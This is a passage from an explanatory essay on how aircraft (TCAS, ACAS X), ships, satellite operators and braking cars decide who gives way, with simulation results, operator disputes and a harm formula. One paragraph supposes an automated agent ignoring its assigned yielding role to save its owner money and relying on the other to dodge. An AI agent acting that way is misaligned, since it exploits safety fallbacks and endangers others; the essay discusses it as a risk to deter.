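Thousands of aircraft had older versions that relied on the address rule for reversals. Chabert reports that the designers decided against abolishing the rule partly because old and new versions might not have worked together. In their second repair, the lower-address computer also monitors the predicted vertical gap at the closest point. If the gap stays too small over several checks, the computer can reverse the advisories even when its own crew is obeying, without identifying what the other crew is doing wrong. The second repair also relaxed the 100-foot requirement.

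A permitted reversal helps only if it comes early enough for the crews to act on it. In an incident over Belgium in July 2001, one crew followed an advisory to descend while the other descended despite an advisory to climb. In Chabert's simulation of the incident with version 7.0, the reversal came one second before the aircraft were closest, too late for either crew to use it. According to the radar data, the aircraft were 108 feet apart vertically.

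The second repair became the main part of version 7.1, whose technical standard came out in June 2008. Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots had done the opposite.

### What the simulations found

In *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (2006), Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar estimated that without the repair this flaw would lead to about one mid-air collision every four years in Europe. That estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from two incidents at one airline, and the 95% confidence interval for the number of such encounters is about 7 to more than 200 a year. But the pilot disobedience that leads to these encounters was certainly common. Monitoring around Boston showed that most pilots failed to respond promptly and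 correctly to advisories, and a fairly large share moved in the wrong direction.

Several teams simulated the repair, most running about a million encounters at a time. They measured the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Some simulations used traffic models based on American or European airspace, while others used a more demanding test model from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

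| Simulation | Both crews obey: version 7.0 | Both crews obey: with repair | One crew ignores its advisory: version 7.0 | One crew ignores its advisory: with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chabert, European model | 2.3% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Chabert, ICAO model | 1.1% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Zeitlin and colleagues, US model | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Zeitlin and colleagues, European model | 2.0% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
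| Zeitlin and colleagues, ICAO model | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The repair helped in every simulation where one crew ignored its advisory, and made almost no difference when both obeyed. The size of the benefit is less certain, since two teams estimated it at 11.0% and 42.2% using the same software and nominally the same model. Obedience mattered more than the repair. Under version 7.0, a near-collision was at least four times as likely when one crew disobeyed, and the repair removed only part of that extra risk. The repair did better in encounters chosen to resemble Überlingen, cutting near-collisions by 46% in an American simulation and 55% in a European one.

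*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) examined about 8.4 million encounters that the FAA had timed to be as difficult as possible. When one pilot ignored the advisory, version 7.1 prevented 648 near-collisions that had happened under version 7.0, but caused or failed to prevent 40 that had not happened under 7.0. When both pilots obeyed, it prevented none and added 23. Most of those 23 involved an aircraft climbing or descending extremely fast, and nearly all involved a rare combination of equipment.

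Version 7.1 therefore slightly increases the risk when both crews obey, to protect obedient crews from disobedient ones. The designers accepted this risk knowingly, but withdrew another part of the proposal because it did more harm when both crews obeyed. Zeitlin and colleagues calculated that the change is worthwhile unless pilots follow about 99% of advisories. Given what the Boston monitoring showed, it was almost certainly the right decision.

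### ACAS X

The FAA has been developing ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, since 2008. TCAS II follows hand-written rules. According to FlightGlobal, ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, instead evaluates millions of possible future states and looks up the best advisory in a numerical table.

The system is based on a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain. The designers give each outcome a penalty, which is very high for a near-collision and much lower for an alert or a reversal. A computer then works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and looks up the advisory. Researchers have also examined the table with formal proofs. Where the risk is low, the system can withhold advisories that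 TCAS II would have issued. It can also issue some that TCAS II would not have.

ACAS X does weigh losses, but its designers set the weights and every airline gets the same ones. An airline can't tell the system that its delays are unusually expensive.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), which added ACAS Xa to the international standards, reports that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS version 7.1, and would produce fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. ACAS Xa keeps the address rule but makes it less strict. The aircraft with the higher address can now start a reversal before it receives a restriction from the other aircraft, or after the other has cancelled its restrictions.

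ACAS Xa can also use the positions that aircraft broadcast, but the standard requires it to check them with its own radio queries before basing an advisory on them.

The 20% improvement comes from simulations, which can reveal only the problems their designers think to include. Chludzinski notes that the in-depth tests of version 7.0 covered only pairs of TCAS aircraft whose pilots both obeyed, so they could not have revealed the flaw behind Überlingen. EUROCONTROL has recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch risks missing from its own simulated encounters.

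In Europe, airlines have been able to choose between ACAS Xa and TCAS version 7.1 since 10 March 2025. FlightGlobal reports that the rule applies to aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or can carry more than 19 passengers. The two systems can coordinate with each other, so airlines don't all have to switch at once.

The United States may go further and make ACAS X compulsory. On 15 April 2026, the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act, which would require it on airliners with 30 or more seats, according to AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026). The bill was a response to the collision of a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. They collided at about 300 feet, too low for TCAS II, which gives no instructions to climb or descend below about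 1,000 feet. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says that the FAA would have to study whether ACAS Xa could issue alerts at lower altitudes. In November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz and families of the victims announced a deal on a stalled airline safety bill that would require all planes in busy airspace to broadcast their location, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

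### Ships: give way or stand on

Ships don't need a coordination message, because their rule relies on geometry that both crews can see. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. When two motor vessels are on crossing paths, the one with the other on its right is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other is the stand-on vessel and must keep its course and speed.

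Suppose a container ship is heading north and a tanker is heading west, approaching from the container ship's right. The container ship gives way, usually by turning right and passing behind the tanker. The tanker keeps its course and speed so that the container ship's crew can predict where the tanker will be.

If two motor vessels meet head-on, both turn right. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it is overtaking. Crews can misjudge which of these situations they are in, so under the regulations a crew that isn't sure whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, and the same goes for meeting head-on. A mistake is therefore more likely to make both vessels act than neither. In fog, when the crews can't see each other, neither vessel is entitled to keep its course and speed and leave the other to give way.

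Motor vessels must also generally keep clear of sailing boats, vessels that are fishing and vessels that cannot manoeuvre properly. The vessel that can turn more easily therefore usually has to, without anyone having to work out how difficult the turn would be for each vessel. Crews can recognise most of these vessels by their lights and signals, though a vessel could display the wrong ones.

The stand-on vessel's duty changes as the danger increases:

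- At first, it must keep its course and speed.
- Once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel isn't taking proper action, it may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. It should not turn left for a vessel on its left if it can help it, because the other may turn right at the same time and they would meet.
- When the vessels are so close that the give-way vessel can't prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help.

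TCAS version 7.0 lacked an effective fallback of this kind. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen followed their instruction to descend until the collision. Under a rule like the maritime one, they would at some point have been allowed, and later required, to stop descending. Pilots can't safely make that judgement in 36 seconds at night, so in version 7.1 the computers make it.

The weakness of the maritime rule is that it doesn't specify a distance or time at which the stand-on vessel may or must act. Human officers use judgement and can talk by radio. Two automated ships from different manufacturers might use different thresholds, so one could begin an emergency turn just as the other began a late but planned one. A give-way captain who knows that the stand-on vessel must eventually turn also has some reason to wait. The law discourages this because the give-way vessel's duty never lapses and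 courts generally divide damages according to fault.

The IMO has also written a code for autonomous cargo ships. In 2025 it planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. The code keeps the give-way and stand-on roles and adds supervision requirements. Each ship must have a human master, who may be on shore but must be able to intervene. Designers must define the conditions in which the ship can operate, and a safe state for it to fall back to when it can't stay within them. A master on shore is a realistic safeguard when ships have ten minutes to resolve a crossing. But the code sets goals and mostly leaves the methods to designers, so two compliant ships could use different criteria for when a stand-on vessel may turn.

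### When an arbitrary rule is fair

Breaking a tie by transponder address makes one aircraft descend for a morally irrelevant reason. Hardly anyone objects, mainly because descending costs so little. Suppose losing a tie costs an airline $50 more in fuel than winning it, which is probably an overestimate. An airline that lost 100 ties a year would be out $5,000, less than the cost of putting the van in the ditch once on the mountain road. It wouldn't be worth delaying the manoeuvre to find out which airline could better afford the fuel.

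Such rules also work better when both sides would lose about the same by giving way. If the vehicles on the mountain road used serial numbers to decide which one took the ditch, and the taxi lost half the time, the average loss would be $8,000, compared with $6,000 if the van always took the ditch. With two airliners, choosing the wrong one to give way adds almost nothing to the loss.

Breaking ties by transponder address doesn't even out across a large fleet the way coin tosses do, because an aircraft normally keeps its address for as long as it stays on the same country's register. Countries receive their addresses in blocks, and Russia's are lower than those of the United States, so a Russian aircraft would win every tie with an American one. This would be unfair if anything valuable depended on winning.

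Geometry at sea varies more. A ferry from Dover to Calais first crosses a lane where ships come from its left and must give way to it. It then crosses a lane where ships come from its right, and it must give way to them. The return trip also crosses one lane of each kind.

The tie-break must also be hard to manipulate. Shipowners already register ships in countries with low taxes and light regulation. If a low transponder address saved $10,000 at each encounter, airlines would have a similar reason to register aircraft wherever the addresses were lowest. A manufacturer could also try to make its computer identify threats slightly earlier, so that it always chose first. Regulators wouldn't certify such a computer, and no airline would pay extra for the right to climb. But on the mountain road, choosing first could save a company thousands of dollars, as it did for the van with the faster radio.

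Disobedience is harder to prevent than manipulation of the tie-break. TCAS version 7.1 and the maritime regulations both protect a party that follows the rules by letting it get out of the way of one that doesn't. Pilots have no financial reason to exploit this, but an agent trying to save its owner $10,000 might well ignore its assigned role and count on the other agent to adapt. The fallback that prevents crashes would then reward the agent that refused to yield, as a careful opponent does in the game of Chicken.

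Removing the fallback would be worse, because honest mistakes would then be fatal. A better remedy is to penalise disobedience afterwards, which requires a record of what each agent was told to do and what it did. Aviation already records much of this. TCAS II can report its advisories to receivers on the ground, and the researchers at Boston compared those reports with radar tracks to see which pilots had gone the wrong way.

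## Satellites: agreements between operators on who moves

There is no general right-of-way rule in orbit, so when two working satellites are about to pass too close, their operators must agree on which one moves. They usually have hours or days to decide, and some still do so by email. But satellites in the largest fleets now plan their own manoeuvres, and two of them could steer into each other before anyone on the ground had read the email.

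### From a warning to a manoeuvre

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. The US Space Force tracks satellites and debris, predicts their paths and warns operators of conjunctions. Each warning includes the two predicted positions and their uncertainty, which an operator can use to calculate the probability of a collision. Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, puts the usual threshold for a manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000.

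That probability is an estimate, and analysts can disagree about it. In April 2021, a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body passed each other without colliding. European observers had put the chance of a collision at one in five, while others had put it at one in fifty.

A manoeuvre uses fuel, which shortens the satellite's working life, and can interrupt its work. A collision would destroy both satellites, and the debris would endanger everyone else's. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues note in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* that the 2009 collision between an American Iridium satellite and a defunct Russian one produced about 2,000 pieces of debris more than ten centimetres across. Much of it will stay in orbit for decades.

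Suppose two satellites are due to pass within 50 metres of each other, and each operator plans to raise its own by 300 metres. Either manoeuvre alone would be enough, but if both go ahead, the satellites will still pass within 50 metres of each other. TCAS prevents this between airliners with a message that rules out one direction, but satellites of different operators have no standard equivalent.

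Operators can send the Space Force their predicted flight paths, including planned manoeuvres, and it checks them against its catalogue every eight hours. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues explain in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that this is too slow for two self-steering fleets. A satellite in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, typically manoeuvres within about five hours of finalising its plan, so two such satellites could each plan and carry out a manoeuvre between checks. The researchers compare this problem to the 2009 collision, but the comparison is loose because one of the satellites in that collision was defunct and couldn't manoeuvre.

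### Aeolus and OneWeb

An early dispute shows how operators managed without a rule. In 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) learned that its Aeolus satellite might hit a Starlink satellite. SpaceX at first decided not to move its satellite because the probability of a collision was only 1 in 50,000. When the probability later rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, ESA wrote again, got no reply, and moved Aeolus on 2 September. One news report claimed that SpaceX had refused to move. According to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, SpaceX said that a fault in its paging system had hidden the later messages, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

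The second dispute came in 2021, as a newly launched satellite from OneWeb, a rival internet company, was climbing past a Starlink satellite. SpaceNews reports that the first forecast, on 30 March, gave a miss distance of 60 metres and a 1.3% chance of a collision. OneWeb moved its satellite on 3 April, after SpaceX switched off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance system. The companies disagree about why. OneWeb told the *Wall Street Journal* that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision.

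Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, gave a different account in a letter to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses communications satellites. He wrote that SpaceX had offered to move and that both companies had agreed to wait for better data. OneWeb needed more time to plan a manoeuvre, so it then decided to move first and asked SpaceX to switch the system off. By the time OneWeb moved, according to Goldman, the probability of a collision had fallen below any normal threshold, and the satellites passed 1,120 metres apart. SpaceX also told the FCC that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements, which OneWeb denied. The FCC was considering a SpaceX licence request that OneWeb opposed, so each company had a reason to make the other look careless.

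Even by SpaceX's account, OneWeb moved its satellite to avoid a danger that turned out not to exist. OneWeb needed more time to manoeuvre than SpaceX did, so it couldn't wait to see whether the danger was real.

### SpaceX moves and NASA keeps its path

Under a contract between NASA and SpaceX, SpaceX makes every avoidance manoeuvre needed between their fleets. NASA publishes its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to the published path. NASA's satellites therefore have much the same role as a stand-on vessel.

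Under the agreement, SpaceX uses fuel to move its satellites, and NASA gives up the freedom to change its plans at short notice, for instance to photograph a flood. Hejduk and colleagues judge that the agreement has worked well, but they doubt that it would scale to several large self-steering fleets, because one operator can't do all the moving.

Making one fleet responsible for moving works only if one side plans slowly. If both can change course within a few hours, the responsible satellite might dodge just as the other makes a routine correction to its orbit, and the two could still collide.

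### Early and late responsibility

SpaceX has a different arrangement, which it calls time-domain deconfliction, for satellites that climb or descend through Starlink's orbits. The operator of the passing satellite is responsible while the conjunction is still far off, and SpaceX is responsible closer to the time.

Suppose the two operators agree to hand over responsibility 24 hours before closest approach (an invented figure). On Monday at noon, they learn of a conjunction due on Wednesday at noon. The passing operator has until Tuesday at noon to change its satellite's path and publish the new one. If the collision probability is still too high then, the Starlink satellite moves. If the passing satellite's thruster has failed, its path stays the same and the Starlink satellite moves without anyone having to call.

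This would have suited both companies in the OneWeb case, because OneWeb needed to decide early and SpaceX wanted to wait for better data. Unlike the maritime rules, such an agreement can also set the exact hour at which responsibility passes to the other operator. The operator handing over responsibility must stop manoeuvring at that hour, or both satellites may dodge at once.

The weakness is that the passing operator can save fuel by doing nothing, since it knows SpaceX will act if it doesn't. SpaceX (2026) wrote in its July report to the FCC that it is difficult to count how often other satellites move under these agreements. An operator that always left the work to SpaceX might therefore be hard to catch.

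### Starling and the shared board

Starling is a group of four small NASA satellites, launched in July 2023 to test how satellites can work together and steer themselves. Its orbit turned out to be close to those of some Starlink satellites. Committing to a path 24 hours ahead would have partly defeated the mission's purpose, so NASA and SpaceX designed a faster way to coordinate.

Both fleets send their planned paths to a computer on the ground, the screening node, which compares each new path with those it already holds. The designers wanted it to return the results in under a minute. An operator can submit a path in any of three ways:

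- As a trial: only the operator that submitted it sees the results, and the node keeps the old path on file.
- As a conditional plan: the node adopts the path only if it creates no conjunction riskier than the operator's own limit.
- As a definite plan: the node adopts the path whatever the risk, and warns both operators of any dangerous conjunction.

The designers first thought that every operator should submit conditional plans, so that the paths on file would never conflict. This amounts to first come, first served, and they found that operators could exploit it. Suppose a burst of solar activity shifts two satellites' expected positions, so that they are now predicted to pass too close. Whichever operator sends the next routine update will have it rejected and will have to move, although it has done nothing wrong. This would encourage operators to send fewer updates, which would make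 everyone less safe. Requiring updates at fixed times would not help much, because a few seconds' difference could still decide who moved.

The designers also considered letting the node choose which satellite should move. Its choices might be more efficient, because it could account for the geometry and each operator's priorities. But operators would have to reveal commercial secrets and accept the node's formula, which the designers thought was unrealistic between countries. The node would also have no power over an operator that ignored it.

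They settled on a shared board, where operators take responsibility voluntarily. Each dangerous conjunction has one of three labels:

- None: neither operator has taken a position, or they are still discussing it.
- Claimed: one operator has promised to move and will submit a new path that solves the problem without creating another. The other should avoid changing course.
- Refused: one operator has declined, and the other knows that it must act alone.

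An operator can legitimately refuse to move its satellite if the satellite has no thruster, the warning came too late, or the risk is below the operator's threshold. An operator can also refuse because it doesn't want to take part.

The node therefore detects the problem and records who has accepted responsibility for it, but does not assign that responsibility. Any two operators can use whatever rule they like and change it at any time. The authorities that license them can inspect the record afterwards and penalise operators that never do their share. This is similar to the remedy for disobedient aircraft, except that there is not yet a rule about who moves for an operator to break.

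Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge a loophole. Suppose one operator must commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before closest approach and the other can wait until 12 hours before. The faster operator can leave the label at "none" until the slower one won't risk waiting any longer and claims the conjunction. They think no system can avoid this problem, and leave it to licensing authorities to issue guidance on a fair division. Under time-domain deconfliction, the slower satellite would often move first too, but both operators would have agreed to this, and the faster one would have promised to act if the slower one didn't.

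The experiment worked, at least in the case NASA has described. SpaceX built the screening service, and NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself. This reversed the usual roles, because SpaceX normally moves when another operator shares its path. NASA had finished the experiment by December 2025 (Hunter, 2025, *NASA Small Spacecraft & Distributed Systems*).

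The NASA and SpaceX test is good evidence that two automated fleets can exchange plans and keep out of each other's way, but much weaker evidence about what happens when both operators want the other to move. NASA and SpaceX were partners who had designed the test together. They also planned to use conjunctions where the risk of collision was too low to normally require a manoeuvre, and to have people handle any serious ones.

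### 207,152 manoeuvres

In the six months to 31 May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, by SpaceX's count. The company says they move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, and sometimes because the predicted miss distance is too small. Other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times, not counting moves made under agreements with SpaceX.

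These are all the company's own figures, from a report that also urges the FCC to demand the same disclosures from its competitors. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) gives a total of more than 355,000 manoeuvres for the year to May 2026, so the pace rose by about 40% between the two halves of that year. Borowitz and colleagues cite just over 25,000 for the six months to May 2023. The fleet has more than doubled since then, but the six-month number of manoeuvres has risen about eightfold. Part of the increase probably comes from the company lowering its threshold for manoeuvring, which was 1 in 100,000 in 2021.

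The contrast between 207,152 and 20 is less serious than it looks, partly because the larger figure includes manoeuvres to avoid debris, which can't move. The operators' different thresholds also matter. Suppose a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite have a 1 in 100,000 chance of colliding. That is 33 times SpaceX's threshold but only a tenth of the usual one, so the Starlink satellite moves and the other company has no reason to act. Many of these manoeuvres may have avoided risks that other operators would have accepted.

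A large fleet has good reason to be more cautious, because small risks add up. If each of the 207,152 encounters had carried a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, ignoring them all would have caused about one collision every eight years. If the average risk had been 1 in 100,000, ignoring them all would have caused about two collisions in those six months. An operator with one satellite and a few such encounters a year can reasonably ignore them.

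### Whether the cautious operator should carry the burden

The difference in thresholds works as an unwritten right-of-way rule under which the more cautious operator moves. This solves much of the coordination problem, since the two operators rarely want to dodge at the same time. But it settles the distribution problem by giving nearly all the work to the more cautious operator. The other operator can simply wait, without making a threat as a player in Chicken would.

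It is arguably fair for SpaceX to make most of the avoidance manoeuvres. Sayers puts Starlink at more than 11,000 of the roughly 18,000 satellites in orbit, so SpaceX is a party to many conjunctions that would not exist without its fleet. It can also spread the manoeuvres across that fleet. Starlink satellites dodged the Chinese satellite Tiantie Keji more often than any other object, making 1,809 manoeuvres in six months, or about ten a day. No small satellite could keep up that rate for long, but these manoeuvres were less than 1% of the Starlink fleet's total, and the average Starlink satellite moves only about once every nine days for all causes combined.

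SpaceX says that its caution is expensive. Even if the company can afford it, the arrangement gives other operators less reason to buy better thrusters, plan faster or lower their own thresholds, because they know Starlink will move. More of the work then falls to SpaceX. If SpaceX raised its threshold to 1 in 10,000, other operators would have to do more, but everyone's satellites, including its own, would be at greater risk in the meantime.

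The arrangement will also become less reliable as other large fleets appear. The Chinese company SpaceSail plans to launch more than 10,000 satellites. If it moves them at as low a collision risk and as quickly as Starlink moves its own, both operators will try to avoid the same close approaches, and they will no longer be able to use the difference in their thresholds to decide which should move.

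A written rule could replace the unwritten one. SpaceNews reports that in 2019 SpaceX's David Goldstein suggested three questions that might settle which satellite should move: which was there first, which has more fuel to spare, and which can move later. The answers can easily conflict, and an operator could misreport how much fuel its satellite has.

Borowitz and colleagues looked for rules based on facts that are easier to check, such as a satellite's mass, its country or the type of organisation that owns it. If two satellites had equal mass, for instance, the one with the lower catalogue number, usually the older one, would move. In a simulation of 5,824 working satellites over one year, making the lighter satellite move used less fuel and spread the work more evenly among operators than making the heavier one move.

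Many university satellites are light and have no thrusters, so they could not obey that rule. A heavier satellite would also produce more debris in a collision, which is a reason to give its owner more responsibility. The simulation left out debris and used the satellites in orbit in January 2023, before most of today's Starlink fleet was launched, so its results on fairness may no longer hold.

### Operators that keep their plans secret

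In October 2026, SpaceX publicly urged all operators to share their flight paths. According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), the company had recorded about 164,000 close approaches in six months within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared their paths.

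At a space congress in Turkey, Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink, showed a chart of the operators that don't share where their satellites will be. Chinese and Russian organisations were prominent, but the chart also included some from the United States, Europe and Japan. Sayers found no official explanation for the secrecy and suspects political rivalry. Military operators have an obvious reason to keep this information secret.

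*Stargaze*, SpaceX's announcement of a tracking system that uses cameras already on its satellites, describes a dangerous case from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, which cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. The system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX believes the older radar-based system would have been too slow.

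Secrecy therefore brings an advantage. NASA gets the right of way over Starlink in return for publishing its plans and keeping to them. An operator that publishes nothing often gets it too, because SpaceX moves its own satellite when it can't reach the other operator. Unlike NASA, that operator can still change course at any time.

The secretive operator still runs a risk, because a collision would destroy its satellite too. SpaceX's report lists 22 cases in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk as planned. Twelve resulted from inconsistent radar tracking, five from a gap in screening after launches, and three from a failure of the website that delivers the warnings. One involved an operator's inaccurate flight path, and only one involved a Russian satellite whose operator had shared no flight path. Secrecy therefore rarely caused a failure directly, and it probably affects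 SpaceX mainly by requiring extra manoeuvres, which the company doesn't count separately.

SpaceX now offers its tracking data free to operators that submit their own paths, which is a sensible incentive to share. But the same tracking system also makes it safer for operators to keep their paths secret, because SpaceX can detect a surprise manoeuvre sooner and get out of the way. A military operator that already has good tracking data has little to gain from the offer.

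Even rivals can share information. In October 2025, China and NASA coordinated to avoid a collision for the first time, though Sayers notes that neither side disclosed more than it had to. Regulators could make sharing a condition of a licence, but this would bind only operators that need a licence from them.

### Who authorises a manoeuvre

*A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that an estimated probability alone should not authorise an automated avoidance manoeuvre. Two close approaches with the same collision probability may call for different responses if one forecast uses old data, one spacecraft has a crew or one satellite is nearly out of fuel. Oktenli would separate the evidence about where the satellites will be, the decision about what is best to do, and the authority to do it. Software that moves a satellite whenever the probability passes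 a threshold combines all three, and an engineer who adjusts the threshold may change the fleet's behaviour without approval.

The argument matters more when there are two principals. One operator's manoeuvre can invalidate the other's forecast and cause the other to move as well, which may create new conjunctions for both. Oktenli doesn't think this chain reaction is inevitable, but concludes that what is best for one satellite may not be safe for all of them. Operators should therefore tell each other who has accepted responsibility, for what period and when that responsibility expires. The Starling board shows who has accepted responsibility, and time-domain deconfliction provides a version of all three pieces of information.

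Oktenli does not want a person to approve every manoeuvre, and the late-2025 encounter shows why requiring that would be dangerous. Operators could authorise small, reversible manoeuvres in advance and require more evidence or human approval for large ones. When the data are poor or communication fails, a satellite should have less freedom to act, and it should not gain more merely because time is running out. Time-domain deconfliction is consistent with this because the operators agree beforehand that the Starlink satellite will take on more responsibility as the conjunction gets closer.

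Oktenli also sees no need for a single worldwide threshold, as long as operators describe their plans in a common language. That may be enough to stop two satellites from dodging into each other, but the more cautious operator would still do most of the moving.

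## Three braking cars: choosing the crash that does least harm

Cars travelling close together in a line may not have room to avoid a collision, as aircraft, ships and satellites usually do if one of them moves in time. When the first car brakes hard, the second may have to either run into it or stop so sharply that the third runs into the second. Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023), in *Ethical V2X*, propose that the middle car make this choice on behalf of all three. It would work out how hard each collision would be and brake to keep the total harm low. Their proposal puts the mountain road's standard of least total harm into equations and applies it to cars that may well have three different owners.

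### The harm formula

Call the cars 1, 2 and 3 from front to back. Car 1 meets an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can. Car 3 also brakes as hard as it can, a moment after the warning. Only car 2 can choose how hard to brake, and it keeps the same deceleration until it stops or hits something. None of the cars steers.

If car 2 runs into car 1, the harm to car 1 is

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × Δv

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and Δv is the closing speed, the difference between the cars' speeds just before they touch. The harm to car 2 is the same except that m₁ goes on top. The mass ratio is there because a collision changes the lighter car's speed more, and accident research links sudden changes of speed to injury. If a 3,000 kg car hits a 1,000 kg car at a closing speed of 4 m/s, the harm is 3 to the light car and 1 to the heavy one.

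Those two shares always add up to the closing speed, so the masses affect how the harm of a single collision is divided between the cars, but not the total. The masses change the total only if there is a second collision, because they determine how fast car 2 is going after the first.

Car 2 then adds up the harm to all three cars, giving each a weight:

H = W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ + W₃H₃

Car 2 minimises total harm when every weight is one, but protects only one car when two of the weights are zero.

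The formula is a crude measure of injury, since a crash at 4 m/s is probably more than twice as bad as one at 2 m/s. Some other researchers feed the same quantities into an S-shaped curve. Squaring the closing speed brings the measure closer to the energy of the crash and can change which option appears least harmful. One crash at 4 m/s does less harm than two at 2.5 m/s by the simple formula (4 against 5), but more by the squared one (16 against 12.5).

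### Gaps of 12 and 10 metres

In the first published example, cars 1 and 3 are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and car 2 at 18 m/s. Cars 1 and 3 can brake at 6 m/s² and car 2 at 7 m/s². Car 2 starts braking 0.5 seconds after car 1, and car 3 starts 0.8 seconds after car 1. The gap between cars 1 and 2 is 12 m, and the gap between cars 2 and 3 is 10 m.

Car 1 stops after 33.3 m, so car 2 has 45.3 m of road. It covers 9 m before its brakes come on and another 162/a₂ metres while braking, where a₂ is its deceleration. Car 2 can stop in time only if a₂ is at least 4.46 m/s².

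Car 3 needs 49.3 m to stop, including 16 m before its brakes come on. Car 3 will hit car 2 unless car 2 travels at least 39.3 m before stopping, so a₂ can be at most 5.34 m/s². If a₂ is between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s², all three cars stop without touching. At 4.86 m/s², car 2 stops 3 m from each of its neighbours.

If car 2 only had to avoid the car ahead, a designer would choose full braking at 7 m/s². Car 2 would then stop with 13 m to spare in front, but car 3 would hit it from behind at a closing speed of about 5.7 m/s (21 km/h). Gentler braking prevents this collision and affects car 1 only by leaving less spare distance behind it, so all three owners should be happy with this choice.

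### Gaps of 5 and 7 metres

The second example changes only the gaps, to 5 m and 7 m. Car 3 still needs 49.3 m to stop and car 1 still uses 33.3 m, so the gaps would have to total at least 16 m to avoid a crash. They total 12 m, so at least two cars will collide however car 2 brakes.

Sidorenko and colleagues calculate the order of the collisions, assuming that cars separate after each impact at 0.3 times their closing speed. If a₂ is below 5.01 m/s², car 2 hits car 1 first and slows abruptly, and car 3 then hits car 2 if a₂ is at least 4.14. If a₂ is above 5.01, car 3 hits car 2 first and pushes it forward, and car 2 then hits car 1 if a₂ is at most 6.62.

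So car 3 escapes when a₂ is below 4.14, car 1 escapes when a₂ is above 6.62, and car 2 never escapes. The 2023 paper reverses the inequality for car 1, giving "less than 6.62", but this must be a slip because it contradicts the order of collisions just described. Its condition for car 3 is correct.

Because the total harm of a single collision is just its closing speed, it can be worked out at the edges of these ranges:

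| Car 2's braking (m/s²) | What happens | Total harm (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 4.14 | Car 2 hits car 1, and car 3 escapes | 4.53 |
| 4.14 to 6.62 | Both collisions happen | Higher, reaching about 7 if the cars are equally heavy |
| Just over 6.62 | Car 3 hits car 2, and car 1 escapes | 4.71 |
| 7 (full braking) | Car 3 hits car 2, and car 1 escapes | 5.19 |

A car that minimised the total would therefore brake at just under 4.14 and hit car 1. But its total would be only 0.18 m/s lower than under the best plan that spares car 1, a difference of less than a slow walking pace. The paper doesn't give the cars' masses. If all three weigh the same and keep braking as before after an impact, the limits are about 4.05 and 6.5, with totals of 4.64 and 4.56 m/s, so the better plan is to let car 3 hit car 2. A small change in load, such as a few heavy suitcases, might be enough to change which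 owner's car is hit.

Car 1's owner can also complain that car 1 would have escaped if every car had braked as hard as it could. The plan with the smallest total harm lowers that total from 5.19 to 4.53 by moving some of the harm from car 3 to car 1. Braking at just over 6.62 keeps nearly all of that reduction and leaves nobody worse off than under full braking.

### What the cars must send

Cars with V2V radios already broadcast short status messages, or heartbeats, with their position and speed. Car 2 could measure some of this with its own radar and cameras, but it couldn't see how heavy car 3 is or how good its brakes are. Under the 2023 scheme it needs three sorts of information by radio:

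- facts that rarely change, which are each car's mass, braking ability, type and weight in the total
- current speeds and distances
- the moments at which cars 1 and 3 start braking

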